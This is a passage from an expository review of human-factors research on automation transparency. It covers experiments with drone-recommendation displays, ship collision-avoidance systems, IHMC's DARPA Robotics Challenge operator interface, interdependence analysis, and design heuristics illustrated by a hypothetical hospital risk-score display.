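The best-known test of the model is *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). College students played an operator directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software offered a preferred plan, A, and an alternative, B. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays.

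In three of the eight missions, plan A was the wrong choice because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report. Students received four messages before each mission, two of them relevant, so they had enough information to catch the mistake.

The most basic display showed only the plan. A second version added the software's reasoning in a text box and a pie chart whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest version also marked uncertainty with see-through wedges and vehicle icons, and with statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

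Bhaskara gives the rates of correct acceptance and rejection for the two fuller displays and the differences from the basic one, from which its approximate rates follow:

| Display | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | About 76% | About 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

A student who accepted every recommendation would have been right in five out of eight missions, or 62.5 percent. With the plan-only display, students were right about 68 percent of the time, so their own judgment added little. Their accuracy rose to about 80 percent when the display showed the system's reasoning and 86 percent when it showed uncertainty.

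Seeing the system's reasoning helped the students with both good and bad plans. The uncertainty information helped almost only with bad ones, perhaps because it gave students a reason to question a recommendation that otherwise looked well supported. Mercado and colleagues found that neither addition slowed the students down or increased their workload, which was measured with both ratings and objective measures.

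These results fit the way the experimenters designed the errors. The software was wrong because it lacked a fact that the student had, so a student who could see which factors it had considered could also see what was missing. The explanations themselves were always accurate.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, repeated the experiment with a redesigned interface. Participants defended a base with a team of unmanned vehicles, again using software that recommended plans. The new display moved most of the explanation below the map and presented it as text and sliding bars. Participants again made better decisions with more transparency, and their workload did not rise significantly, but this time they took longer to respond. Stowers and colleagues attributed the delay to the extra information people had to process.

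It is difficult to say which information produced the improvement in this second experiment, because two accounts describe its three displays differently. Stowers and colleagues list basic information, then added reasoning, then added uncertainty. The 2018 account of the project lists reasoning, then added predictions, then added uncertainty. In both, the fullest display includes uncertainty.

People may not like seeing uncertainty even when it helps them. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which discusses two studies of this kind, found that transparency generally improved performance, trust and perceived usability, but that showing uncertainty could lower usability and trust. Lower trust is not necessarily a failure here, and a designer who chose the display with the highest ratings might remove information that helped users reject bad advice.

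### When extra detail did not help

Another Army project shows that a small addition can undo the benefit of an explanation. Participants in experiments by Wright and colleagues guided a convoy through a simulated town while watching for threats and answering messages. A program called RoboLeader sometimes recommended changing the route. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

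Participants who saw only the reason accepted fewer bad recommendations than those who saw no reason, although Bhaskara notes that their overall rate of correct decisions was only marginally higher. Participants who also saw the age of the report accepted about as many bad recommendations as those who saw no reason. A one-hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret, because the fog may have cleared or become worse. Both of these groups trusted RoboLeader more than those who saw only the reason did.

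Participants in those trials knew little about the alternative route. In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants information about both routes, and the explanations then had little overall effect. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that the results depended on how prone people said they were to complacency. Explanations appeared to hurt the performance of the more complacent participants more than they helped anyone else. A person who already has the facts needed to check a recommendation may gain little from reading the software's reasons for it.

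Adding predictions to a display can also make performance worse. In an earlier route-planning experiment by Wright's group, reviewed by Bhaskara, participants directed a team of soldiers and a robot while trying to conserve resources. They used the most fuel when the display showed only basic information and the least when it also showed reasoning. When it added predictions of how each choice would affect resources for the whole mission, fuel use rose again. Battery use did not differ significantly, and in a version without the robot, the display made no difference to resource use.

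These experiments measured decisions rather than situation awareness. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested awareness directly in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, using a simulated ground robot that travels with soldiers on foot. They divided 45 college students into three groups of 15. Every group saw coloured icons showing the condition of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications. Two groups also saw zones on the map where shelling, terrain or radio conditions might help or hinder the robot. One of those two groups also saw markings for uncertain zones and a prediction of the robot's resources at the end of the route.

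The students watched the robot move and periodically answered questions. An overall statistical test showed some difference between the groups, but follow-up tests showed no significant difference between any two. Average scores on the four questions in the main comparison were 78, 78 and 76 percent, from the simplest display to the fullest. Workload did not differ significantly either.

The choice of questions accounts for part of this result. When asked why one of the robot's resources had fallen, students with the simplest display scored 31 percent, compared with 86 percent for those who saw the zones and 79 percent for those with the fullest display. Boyce and colleagues left this question out of the three-way comparison because the simplest display didn't contain the answer. That was fair to the students who used it, but it meant the comparison didn't test the knowledge that the zones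 were meant to provide. The remaining questions, such as which resources were currently green, mainly tested whether the additions distracted people from the basics, and apparently they didn't.

The students also ignored parts of the display. When asked which parts they had used or found useful, 12 of the 15 students with the fullest version named the current-status icons, three named the zones, and none named the predictions or the uncertainty markings. Boyce and colleagues treated the experiment as a pilot because the groups were small.

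Selkowitz and colleagues later tested a redesigned display for the same robot. Each participant used four versions of it while also watching for threats, and the experimenters paused the simulation to ask SAGAT-style questions. People understood the robot's reasons and anticipated its future state better when the display included predictions than when it showed reasoning without them. Their knowledge of the basic facts was about the same with every version, and marking uncertainty gave no further benefit. Workload stayed the same across versions.

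Oddly, adding only the robot's main reason for acting to the basic version did not significantly improve people's understanding of its reasoning. The predictions may have helped people make sense of the reason, since it is easier to understand why a robot is avoiding rough ground if the display also shows how much battery the rough ground would use.

### Australian experiments on transparent advice

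Mercado's students rejected more bad advice when they could see the reasoning behind it. Australian researchers have since run larger experiments of the same kind and found this result harder to reproduce. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates each made 200 choices between two unmanned vehicles, with up to 25 seconds for each choice.

The better vehicle depended on its travel time, its fuel consumption and how easily others could detect it. Each factor had a percentage weight, and conditions along the route, such as rain, could raise or lower the values. A program called the Recommender did the calculation and proposed a vehicle, and it was right 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out a relevant condition, miscalculated its effect, or both.

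With low transparency, students saw how much weight the Recommender gave to each measure. With high transparency, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each measure, and bar graphs showing how it had adjusted the scores. A careful student could find a mistake by noticing, for instance, rain on the map but no rain symbol above the relevant bar. Some good recommendations also contained harmless mistakes, so that students couldn't simply reject the advice whenever they saw an error.

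*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that, with high transparency, students accepted more of the system's good advice but did not reject more of its bad advice. They also made correct decisions faster, rated their workload lower, and gave the system higher scores for trust and usability.

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, helps to separate better judgment from greater willingness to agree. If H is the proportion of good recommendations a person accepts and F is the proportion of bad ones, then:

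- Sensitivity, or d′, is z(H) − z(F). It measures how well the person tells good advice from bad.
- Bias, or c, is −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]. A negative value means that the person leans towards accepting.

Here, z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who accepts 80 percent of good advice and 80 percent of bad advice has a sensitivity of zero and a strong bias towards accepting.

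High transparency increased the Australian students' sensitivity as well as their bias towards accepting, so they did not just become more agreeable. Applied to the average rates in Mercado's experiment, the formulas give a sensitivity of about 0.8 with the plan-only display, 1.6 with reasoning and 2.1 with uncertainty. In that experiment, though, the bias towards accepting was weakest with the fullest display (about −0.17, compared with −0.29 for the plan alone).

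The tasks may explain some of this difference. Mercado's students had to notice that a message made the software's reasoning out of date, while the Australian students had to check its arithmetic within 25 seconds. The bars made the advice look well reasoned even when one bar was wrong. This resembles the cockpit problem of looking at a label without working out what it means, but without eye-tracking we can't tell how closely the students examined the graphs.

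The high-transparency display explained the system's reasoning better, but it also showed calculated scores that students would otherwise have had to work out or do without. Either difference could explain the lower workload.

Other Australian studies have had similar or worse results. Two by Tatasciore's group found that transparency helped people tell good advice from bad, mainly by helping them accept good advice, and again made them more willing to agree with the system. A 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues found that more transparency made people worse at rejecting bad advice and at telling it apart from good advice.

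#### Less reliable advice

The reliability of the advice affects how people use an explanation. In a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants learned before each block of trials how reliable the software would be. When they expected it to be less reliable, they tended to reject good advice as well as bad. More transparency led them to reject good advice less often and helped them catch more of the bad advice.

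Transparency did not stop participants from accepting the software's mistakes when they expected it to be highly reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suggested that they may not have examined the explanations closely. Norman worried about the same complacency in automated cars. Explanations are most useful to people who already have a reason to check the system, and people have few such reasons when it is reliable.

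The 2024 experiment tested a possible remedy by having the Recommender label each piece of advice "highly" or "somewhat" confident for about half of the participants. They learned in training that these labels meant 90 and 60 percent confident. The "somewhat confident" label was meant to prompt people to study the graphs when a mistake was most likely.

When the Recommender was labelled only somewhat confident, students rejected more of its bad advice, but they also rejected more good advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. These effects roughly cancelled out, so students with the labels did no better overall than students without them. The labels also didn't make the high-transparency display more useful for catching errors.

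An earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter found that confidence information helped pilots decide how to respond to ice on their aircraft. Advice marked as low-confidence in that experiment was correct only 25 percent of the time, so pilots could improve their results by doing the opposite. When such advice is correct 60 percent of the time, someone who can't check it does better to accept it. Confidence labels can help people decide when to check advice more carefully, but people still have to find the mistake themselves.

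### Ships and nuclear control rooms

Most participants so far were students who had learned the task that day. Koen van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, instead dealt with professional navigators who might one day supervise ships that steer themselves. The work began with observations and interviews with 11 navigators to find out what they need to know when avoiding a collision. Five navigators then helped develop the displays in workshops.

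*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports the experiment that followed. In it, 34 navigators viewed the output of a system for avoiding collisions and groundings and interpreted 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four displays differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

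More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. It was particularly useful in heavy traffic. Complex traffic generally impaired awareness, but greater transparency cancelled out its effect on the navigators' understanding of the system's reasoning.

Participants took longer to grasp what the system had decided and planned when the display included its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore warn developers to be careful about using such displays when time is short. On Asiana flight 214, the crew would have had to divide their attention between the airspeed and an explanation that took several seconds to read. A designer could keep the decision and planned action always visible and let the operator consult the full reasoning when there is time.

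The experiment tested how well and how quickly navigators understood the system, but not whether they would have taken over at the right moment and avoided a collision. Accurate knowledge of a system's plan is only useful if the person can recognise a bad plan and act on it.

In nuclear power plants, control-room automation may carry out a long sequence of steps instead of proposing a single plan, so an operator needs to follow its progress as well as its reasons. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2020 rating scale for how far "out of the loop" people feel reflects this. It covers whether they can track the program's execution, find the components it needs, understand the effects of its steps and tell whether it is introducing deviations.

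Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) tested transparency with experts in nuclear plant control. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* groups their work with realistic studies of soldiers, navigators and people supervising automated driving, which generally supported the idea that transparency improves performance. It also cites their work when arguing that the right design depends on the job. For example, a bar graph comparing two drones has no obvious equivalent for a program that opens and closes valves.

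In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same out-of-the-loop scale with 22 undergraduates. The students worked with one program that recommended unmanned vehicles and another that held a vessel on a set path. For the vehicles, the more transparent display showed how the program calculated its scores. For the vessel, it also analyzed the abnormal readings that the basic version only pointed out.

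Accuracy rose from about 75 percent to 82 percent with the more transparent displays. The students also rated their awareness higher and their workload lower, and felt less out of the loop. But the vessel display also helped with the diagnosis the students had to make, in addition to showing the system's reasoning. Xu and colleagues measured awareness with self-ratings, which tend to follow confidence and workload.

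In their first experiment, with 12 students, monitoring two systems at once instead of one at a time raised average workload from about 40 to 48 points, even though the total number of tasks stayed the same. In the second experiment, the more transparent displays lowered workload by between five and six points. If an employer gives each operator another machine to watch because the display is better, the operator could easily end up with more work than before.

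### Do awareness, workload and performance improve together?

Several reviews of this research have mostly found benefits from transparency. Van de Merwe's 2022 review of 17 experiments found the most promising results when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised its work, rather than only monitoring it. The 2024 Australian paper cites that review, a 2020 review by Bhaskara and colleagues, and a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without taking longer or working harder.

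Bhaskara's 2017 review of five studies reached a more cautious conclusion. Showing a system's reasoning usually improved decisions, but adding predictions or uncertainty did not reliably improve them further. Their findings on trust and usability conflicted, possibly because the studies used different interfaces and included different information at the same level of transparency. Designers therefore can't assume that a Level 3 display is better than a Level 2 display.

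The main experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Situation awareness | Decisions | Time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Not measured | More accurate | No change | No change |
| Stowers and colleagues | Not reported | More accurate | Slower | No significant change |
| Boyce and colleagues | No two groups differed | Not measured | Not measured | No significant change |
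| Selkowitz and colleagues | Better with predictions | Not measured | Not reported | No change |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Not measured | More accurate, but no more bad advice rejected | Faster | Lower |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | Better | Not measured | Slower when reasoning was shown | No change |
| Xu and colleagues | Higher by self-rating | More accurate | Not reported | Lower |

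The results were most consistent for workload. None of these experiments found that transparency increased it significantly, although Chen and colleagues had reasonably expected that people would work harder to process more information. But transparency sometimes slowed people down, and measuring only workload would have missed the delays that Stowers and van de Merwe found.

The link between awareness and performance is much less certain. In the theory behind the SAT model, a transparent display improves a person's understanding of the system, which then leads to better decisions. But most of the experiments with the best evidence on either awareness or decisions did not measure the other. Xu's experiment found that both improved, but it relied on self-ratings and did not show that one caused the other. Bhaskara called for direct tests of this link in 2017.

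A display could also improve decisions by doing part of the calculation, or by making people more willing to accept advice that is usually right. In the Australian task, a student who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75 percent without understanding anything about the Recommender. Researchers need to question people about the system and score their decisions in the same experiment, with separate scores for good and bad advice.

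The simulated tasks also limit how far these findings apply. Students in the 2024 experiment had only one job and learned after every choice whether they and the Recommender had been right. An operator in the field has other work and may not find out for hours, if ever. The studies with professionals suggest that the benefits extend beyond students, but even the ship experiment asked navigators to interpret situations, not to make decisions and face the consequences.

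The software was also wrong in a quarter of the Australian trials and three-eighths of Mercado's, far more often than anyone would tolerate in a working system. Experimenters need frequent errors to collect enough data, but these also give participants a reason to stay alert. Gegoff found that people checked less effectively when they expected high reliability, which suggests that transparency would do less to help an operator catch one bad recommendation in a thousand.

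The experimenters made sure that each display accurately showed what the simulated software had done. Even the Recommender's mistakes were visible in its graphs, as a missing rain symbol or a wrong number. If an explanation left out the factor that actually caused a recommendation, an operator could study it carefully and still not find the error.

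## Disaster robots: working out what operator and robot must tell each other

The SAT model lists types of information that an operator might need, but a designer still has to work out which facts matter for a particular job. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) proposed a method for this. The designer studies how person and robot depend on each other at each step of a task, then derives what each must be able to see, predict and change. Members of the group used the method on a team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) that entered a competition for disaster-response robots.

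### Starting from interdependence

Johnson and colleagues argue that dividing work between a robot and its operator doesn't remove the need to coordinate it. Robot designers have often started with that division, giving the machine what it does well and the person everything else, and some systems also move tasks back and forth as conditions change. But if a robot has the job of picking up a hose, the operator still has to know whether its grip is firm before sending it across the room.

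They start instead from interdependence, the relationships the parties use to manage their dependencies in joint activity. Some dependencies are "hard", as when a robot that can lift only 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. Others are "soft", meaning the robot could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning that it has started to rain. A more capable robot has fewer hard dependencies, but soft ones remain as long as the person can notice or do something useful that the robot can't.

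Help can also create a new dependency. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around needs a way to control where the dog goes. Designers therefore have to re-examine the whole system each time they add support.

### The interdependence analysis table

The method's main tool is a table, which the designer fills in as follows:

1. Split the task into subtasks and list what each one requires, such as sensing, interpreting, deciding or acting.
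2. List the ways the team could do it. The robot might perform a subtask with the person supporting it, or the other way round.
3. For each requirement, rate how well the performer could manage alone and how much the supporter could help.
4. Choose which arrangements to support, and work out what each party must observe, predict and direct for them to succeed.

The ratings use four colours, whose meaning depends on the role:

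| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Must help for the task to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Johnson and colleagues work through an example from Terrence Fong's 2001 research on a robot that asks for help with navigation. The subtask is avoiding obstacles, and one requirement is judging whether the robot can drive through whatever is in front of it. The robot sometimes gets this wrong, so as performer it is yellow. A person could make the judgment more reliable, so the supporter is yellow too. If the designer decides to support this arrangement, three requirements follow:

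- **Observability.** The person is somewhere else, so the interface has to show them the obstacle.
- **Predictability.** The person must be able to count on the robot to ask for help before it proceeds.
- **Directability.** The person's answer must change what the robot does.

Fong's interface met all three. When the robot was unsure, a handheld computer showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question, and the answer determined whether the robot drove on. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself. A continuous video feed would also have shown the obstacle, but the person would have had to keep watching it to notice when the robot needed help.

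The table gives the designer a way to test a proposed interface, but it doesn't produce the picture and the question. Johnson and colleagues say the aim is sufficient information, because too much can be as harmful as too little.

### What IHMC's operator saw

DARPA, the US military's research agency, created the DARPA Robotics Challenge to encourage the development of robots that could help after disasters. In the first round, held in simulation in 2013, teams remotely operated a model of Atlas, a humanoid robot, as it walked over rough ground, drove a car, and connected a hose to a spigot. DARPA delayed communications by at least half a second and rewarded teams for sending less data, partly to encourage autonomy. The IHMC team accepted a penalty for sending more data so that its operator could take a larger part in the work.

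Its table for picking up the hose led to different decisions for different subtasks. The robot had to balance by itself, because the operator couldn't react quickly enough through the delay. The operator could recognise the hose easily, so the team didn't write software for that. Either the operator or the robot could position the hand for a grasp, but neither was perfectly reliable, so the team supported both.

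The robot also couldn't check its own grip. The operator could, but the robot's hand hid the hose from its camera. IHMC therefore built a three-dimensional model of the scene from the robot's sensor data, which the operator could view from any angle. A second view beside it showed live video from the robot's position. In the five hose runs, the operator changed the angle an average of 34 times per run and gave 87 percent of commands through the movable view.

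The operator also had to give the robot information. The operator placed a virtual hose in the scene, and the robot used the hose's position to plan its steps. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose no longer lined up with the sensor data. The operator could see the error and correct it by dragging the hose back into place, and did so 34 times over the five runs.

### Previewing and correcting the robot's motion

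Before moving the robot's arm, the operator positioned a virtual arm, which was green if the real one could reach that position and red if it couldn't. For walking, the interface displayed the planned footsteps on the terrain. According to the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017), the team's final report, each footstep's colour showed its risk, based on its tilt and distance from the previous step. The operator could move a single footstep or choose another route.

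These previews suited a slow connection. A half-second delay makes it hard to steer an arm continuously, but matters much less if the operator can check a whole movement before sending it.

The operator used the virtual arm for 99 percent of arm commands and controlled individual joints for the other 1 percent. Without individual joint control, three of the five hose runs would have failed. A designer who removed rarely used controls to simplify the interface would have removed joint control.

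The team had also tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of commands and replaying it. This often failed, because the hand didn't always end up in the right place and the operator had no chance to check it. IHMC then had the script pause and preview each step, which made it observable and predictable. The operator could now see a mistake coming, but still had to abandon the script and record a new one. The script was not much use until the final version made it directable as well, by letting the operator change, repeat or skip any step.

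In competition, the team ran about ten scripts in each hose run, and half of them needed no intervention. The operator paused scripts nine times per run on average and corrected seven actions. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, and the team recovered each time by trying again or using another approach.

The interface mostly showed the operator the next action and whether the robot could carry it out, with little about why the software had chosen a movement. That was often enough, because the operator could see when a hand was misplaced. But a drone operator can't judge a recommended route by looking at it if the route is based on a fuel calculation.

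### Moving to a real robot

The displays in the drone experiments accurately represented the software, but IHMC could no longer rely on the display being accurate once it had a real Atlas. The arms' joint-angle sensors were slightly off, so the virtual arm could be in a different place from the real one. The laser scanner also produced false points around the edges of objects. IHMC calibrated the arms and showed the operator the laser points detected on the robot's own body. If those points didn't match the virtual arm, the operator knew the model was wrong.

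For the second round, the Trials, the team added a virtual door. The operator lined it up with the door in the camera image, then right-clicked it to send the robot through. The virtual door drifted out of position as the robot moved, so the operator sometimes had to line it up again. The connection alternated between a good one with a 0.1-second delay and a worse one with a tenth of the capacity and a 1-second delay.

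The interface didn't prevent every mistake. The robot fell during the valve task after the team forgot to make it stand up before walking, although they already knew it had a weak knee. In the Finals, a co-pilot read out reminders from a checklist based on mistakes made in practice.

### Results, and what a competition can show

IHMC finished first or second in all three rounds:

| Round | Task | IHMC's result |
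|---|---|---|
| Virtual Robotics Challenge, 2013 | Three simulated tasks, five times each | First of 26 teams, with 52 of 60 points |
| Trials, 2013 | Eight separate tasks with a real robot | Second |
| Finals, 2015 | Eight tasks within one hour | Second; completed all eight in 50 minutes 26 seconds |

IHMC's robot completed the Finals course on the second day, after falling twice on the first. According to The Robot Report, its operator could take control when the robot seemed stuck, and Carnegie Mellon's third-placed team used a similar method.

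IHMC won the simulated round, and the runner-up, Worcester Polytechnic Institute, scored 39 points. Each team's robot fell 12 times. Johnson and colleagues attribute IHMC's win to its ability to recover from problems. In one driving run, the car left the road and the jolt moved the robot out of position, so the automatic method of putting the car into reverse failed. The operator could see what had happened and got the car into reverse another way.

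Matthew Johnson gave another example in Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects*. Some teams missed the target when their robots had to cut a hole in a wall. IHMC never missed, and its operator could adjust the position, size and depth of the cut. Johnson guessed that the teams that missed had a single "cut the wall" command.

The rankings don't show how much the interface mattered, because the teams differed in many other ways. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) had its own walking software and trained its operators intensively. To qualify as an operator for the simulated round, a team member had to score full marks repeatedly, and requalify whenever the software changed. For the Finals, the team also fitted the car with a special steering handle, accelerator pedal and step. IHMC says a major reason for its success was designing the software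 so that if one piece crashed, the robot could keep working while the team restarted that piece. DARPA's evaluators also saw several causes of success across teams. Boston Engineering's *Summary of Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Research and Findings* (2022) lists operators' technique and training, simulating actions in advance, and combining data from several sensors.

Even if the interface did make the difference, another method might have led to the same design. Johnson and colleagues, who were assessing their own method, acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented these features without it. Measuring the effect of the previews would require the same operators to use the same robot with and without them. Testing the method would require several design teams to tackle the same problem, with only some using the table.

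### Asking the people who do the job

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, published the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), which describes a different way to find out what an interface should show. The method starts with interviews of people who already do the job or train others to do it. The guide recommends at least three to five experts for each role, so a system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager would need at least nine interviews of about 90 minutes each.

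The interviewer describes the planned system, asks about the hardest parts of the job, and then spends an hour on how the person and the machine might work together. One question is "What do you want the automation to tell you as it's working for you?" The interviewer also asks about a time when the expert was confused about what a system was doing, and keeps asking for specific incidents because experts tend to describe their work in general terms.

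Analysts then sort the answers under ten themes, including observability, predictability, directability, trust and directing attention. They use the answers to make the guide's general requirements specific. One of these is that an operator must be able to redirect the automation's tasks. For an automated telescope, this becomes a requirement that the operator can change the scan pattern and intervene if the telescope starts to close its dome.

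Interviews can uncover local knowledge that a designer filling in a table would probably miss. In interviews about an Army planning tool, one request was for a way to overrule the software's route analysis, because a dry creek bed may be impassable after three days of rain. But experts can't easily describe problems with a machine they have never used. Someone who has always picked up hoses by hand has little reason to mention that a robot's hand might hide the hose from its camera. The two methods work well together because interviews supply the task knowledge, and the designer can use the table to check each step for dependencies that nobody mentioned.

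### The cost of the analysis

Both methods take a lot of work. McDermott and colleagues warn that analysing the interviews is time-consuming, although they suggest shortcuts such as focusing on the most relevant themes. An interdependence table can cover a single subtask, such as picking up a hose, and its ratings change as the design develops. IHMC's operator, for instance, could not see the hose until the team added video.

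Johnson and colleagues reply that the table also saves work by showing where effort will be useful. IHMC had only nine months to prepare for the simulated round, and avoided building either a hose recogniser or a complex system for walking around obstacles. Their claim is plausible, but they don't report how many hours the analysis took, so we can't tell whether it saved more time than it used.

A more serious objection is that the designer has to know the task in advance. DARPA withheld details such as the positions of objects, and IHMC coped by giving its operator several ways to do each job. But the team knew what the jobs would be and practised most of them for months. In the Trials, it scored no points on the ladder task, which it had never practised. Lack of practice may explain this better than any flaw in the table, but the failure still shows that IHMC's flexibility had limits.

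Designers can analyse small actions that recur in many tasks, so that they don't have to repeat the work for each task. After the Finals, IHMC built longer behaviours from reusable pieces such as walking to a location or grasping an object. Each behaviour could report its state and planned actions, and the operator could pause it, correct a misplaced footstep and let it continue. However, a new combination of familiar actions can still create dependencies that the designer didn't foresee.

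Researchers have also adapted the method for AI systems whose behaviour is hard to check by reading their code. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* uses a modified version to define how people and weapons with machine-learning components should interact, and to identify the functions most critical to safety. In *Who Is Helping Whom?* (2026), Biswas, Palod and colleagues measure interdependence in teams of people and trained AI agents. They argue that evaluations usually score only task completion and overlook how team members work together.

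## A design checklist for teamwork, and a test with nurses

A checklist is quicker to use than an interdependence table. In a heuristic evaluation, a method usability specialists have used since the early 1990s, a few evaluators check a design against a list of general principles and note any violations. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, propose fourteen heuristics for machines that share work with people. They intend their list to extend the usability heuristics, which they believe deal mainly with a user's actions and a system's responses.

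### What the usability list covers

The best-known usability list comes from Jakob Nielsen, who developed the first version with Rolf Molich in 1990. Nielsen (1995) explains in *10 Usability Heuristics for User Interface Design* that he later refined the list by statistically analyzing 249 usability problems to find the set of principles that best explained them. He describes the principles as rules of thumb.

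His first heuristic is that a system should "always keep users informed about what is going on", so the list includes the feedback that Norman wanted. The third, user control, resembles directability but is narrower. Nielsen Norman Group's *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics* explains that people often do things by mistake and need a clearly marked "emergency exit". Such an exit lets people undo their own mistakes, whereas directability lets them change what a machine is doing on its own.

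Suppose a hospital installs a program that estimates each patient's chance of needing emergency care in the next 12 hours. A nurse on the night shift has eight patients. The display gives each of them a row with a name, a bed number, a percentage and a coloured bar. Here is how it might do on the ten heuristics, under the names that Müller-Birn (2023), in *Heuristic Evaluation*, gives them:

| Usability heuristic | The risk display |
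|---|---|
| Visibility of system status | Each score has the time of its last update |
| Match between system and the real world | The score is a percentage chance of an emergency, in words nurses use |
| User control and freedom | The nurse can bring back an alert she dismissed by accident |
| Consistency and standards | Colours and layout match the hospital's other software |
| Error prevention | The program asks for confirmation before silencing a patient's alerts |
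| Recognition rather than recall | All eight patients are on one screen |
| Flexibility and efficiency of use | The nurse can sort patients by bed or by risk |
| Aesthetic and minimalist design | Each patient has one number and one bar |
| Help with errors | If the network fails, a plain message explains how to reconnect |
| Help and documentation | A short guide is one click away |

At 3 a.m. the man in bed 6, who is recovering from surgery, has a score of 8 percent and a short green bar. Over the past four hours his breathing has sped up from 16 to 22 breaths a minute. The clip that measures his blood oxygen slipped off his finger at 1 a.m., and since then the program has reused the last reading, a healthy 97 percent. The nurse sees "8%, updated 03:00" and goes to two other patients first.

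The time on the display is correct, because the program did recalculate the score at 3 a.m. An alert evaluator might still object under "visibility of system status", which is broad enough to include the age of the oxygen reading. But nothing on the list prompts the evaluator to check it, and the minimalism heuristic encourages designers to leave it out, because the easiest way to get a clean screen is to remove the readings behind the score.

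Hospitals use scores like this. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, a system that produces an easy-to-read hourly risk score from how often and when nurses check on a patient. Its developers ran a randomized trial and credit the system with faster interventions and lives saved, so a simple score can be useful. Nurses would still benefit from knowing what goes into it, because if a low score led a nurse to check on a patient less often, the less frequent checks might help keep the score low.

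### The fourteen heuristics

Jalaeian and colleagues group their heuristics under five things that a team has to do. The letter in each code stands for the group:

| Group | Heuristic | What the display should do |
|---|---|---|
| Event detection | D1. Identifiable and distinguishable signals | Make important signals easy to notice and hard to confuse |
| | D2. Emergent patterns | Arrange data so that unusual events look unusual |
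| Sensemaking | S3. Matching real-world complexity and uncertainty | Show the relationships a person needs to understand the situation |
| | S4. Data in context | Put current values beside past, expected and related ones |
| Adaptability | A5. Minimum viable assertiveness | Interrupt and advise no more forcefully than necessary |
| | A6. Defer to people | Let people take full control |
| | A7. Modulating involvement | Let people do more or less of the work as conditions change |
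| Perspective-shifting | P8. Big picture and details | Show both at once, without discarding data |
| | P9. Fluid shifts between perspectives | Make it clear how one view relates to another |
| Coordination | C10. Global explanations | Explain how the machine generally turns data into results |
| | C11. Local explanations | Explain the current result |
| | C12. Clarity in modes and mode changes | Show the mode, what it does and what will end it |
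| | C13. Predictable behaviour | Let people anticipate what the machine will do |
| | C14. Anomaly and misalignment | Reveal where the machine's picture of the world is wrong |

The risk display already falls short on checklist items that come before the coordination group. S3 recommends numbers, icons and pop-ups for simple, predictable situations, and graphs that are always visible for complex and uncertain ones. A patient recovering from surgery is closer to the second kind, but the display shows his condition only as a number. S4 addresses a similar problem with values shown without context. A marathon runner's resting heart rate can be low enough to set off a hospital alarm repeatedly, and staff who can see what is normal for that patient will know that the threshold is wrong.

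P8 conflicts most directly with minimalism, because designers who follow it must organise data without reducing it. A small graph of each patient's last 12 hours would take up more of the screen than a bar, but the nurse could glance at its shape and look more closely only when something had changed.

A7 applies to the design of the job as well as the display. If the hospital gave the nurse twelve patients instead of eight because the program saves time, she might no longer be able to assess them all without it, though she would still be responsible for them. Jalaeian and colleagues say that people need enough time to monitor the automation and step in. An evaluator can't check this by looking at the display alone.

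#### How the list was made

Largely the same group set out ten requirements for machines in an earlier paper, *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* (Morey, Walli and colleagues, 2023). They argued that forty years of research on people and automation had made little large-scale impact, partly because researchers had not put their findings into language designers could use.

The requirements came from a review of 120 articles on subjects including display design, human factors and psychology. Eight practitioners then used them to evaluate five designs, and the group revised the list. Another thirteen practitioners, with one to 25 years of experience, each applied the revised list to two technologies. They scored every heuristic from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied), explained each score and commented on the wording. Their comments led to the fourteen heuristics.

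This process tested whether practitioners could understand and use the list, not whether a display that scores well helps people do better work. Jalaeian and colleagues say that the heuristics still need empirical evaluation. They also don't report a comparison with Nielsen's list, so good evaluators might find many of the same problems with either list.

### The coordination heuristics

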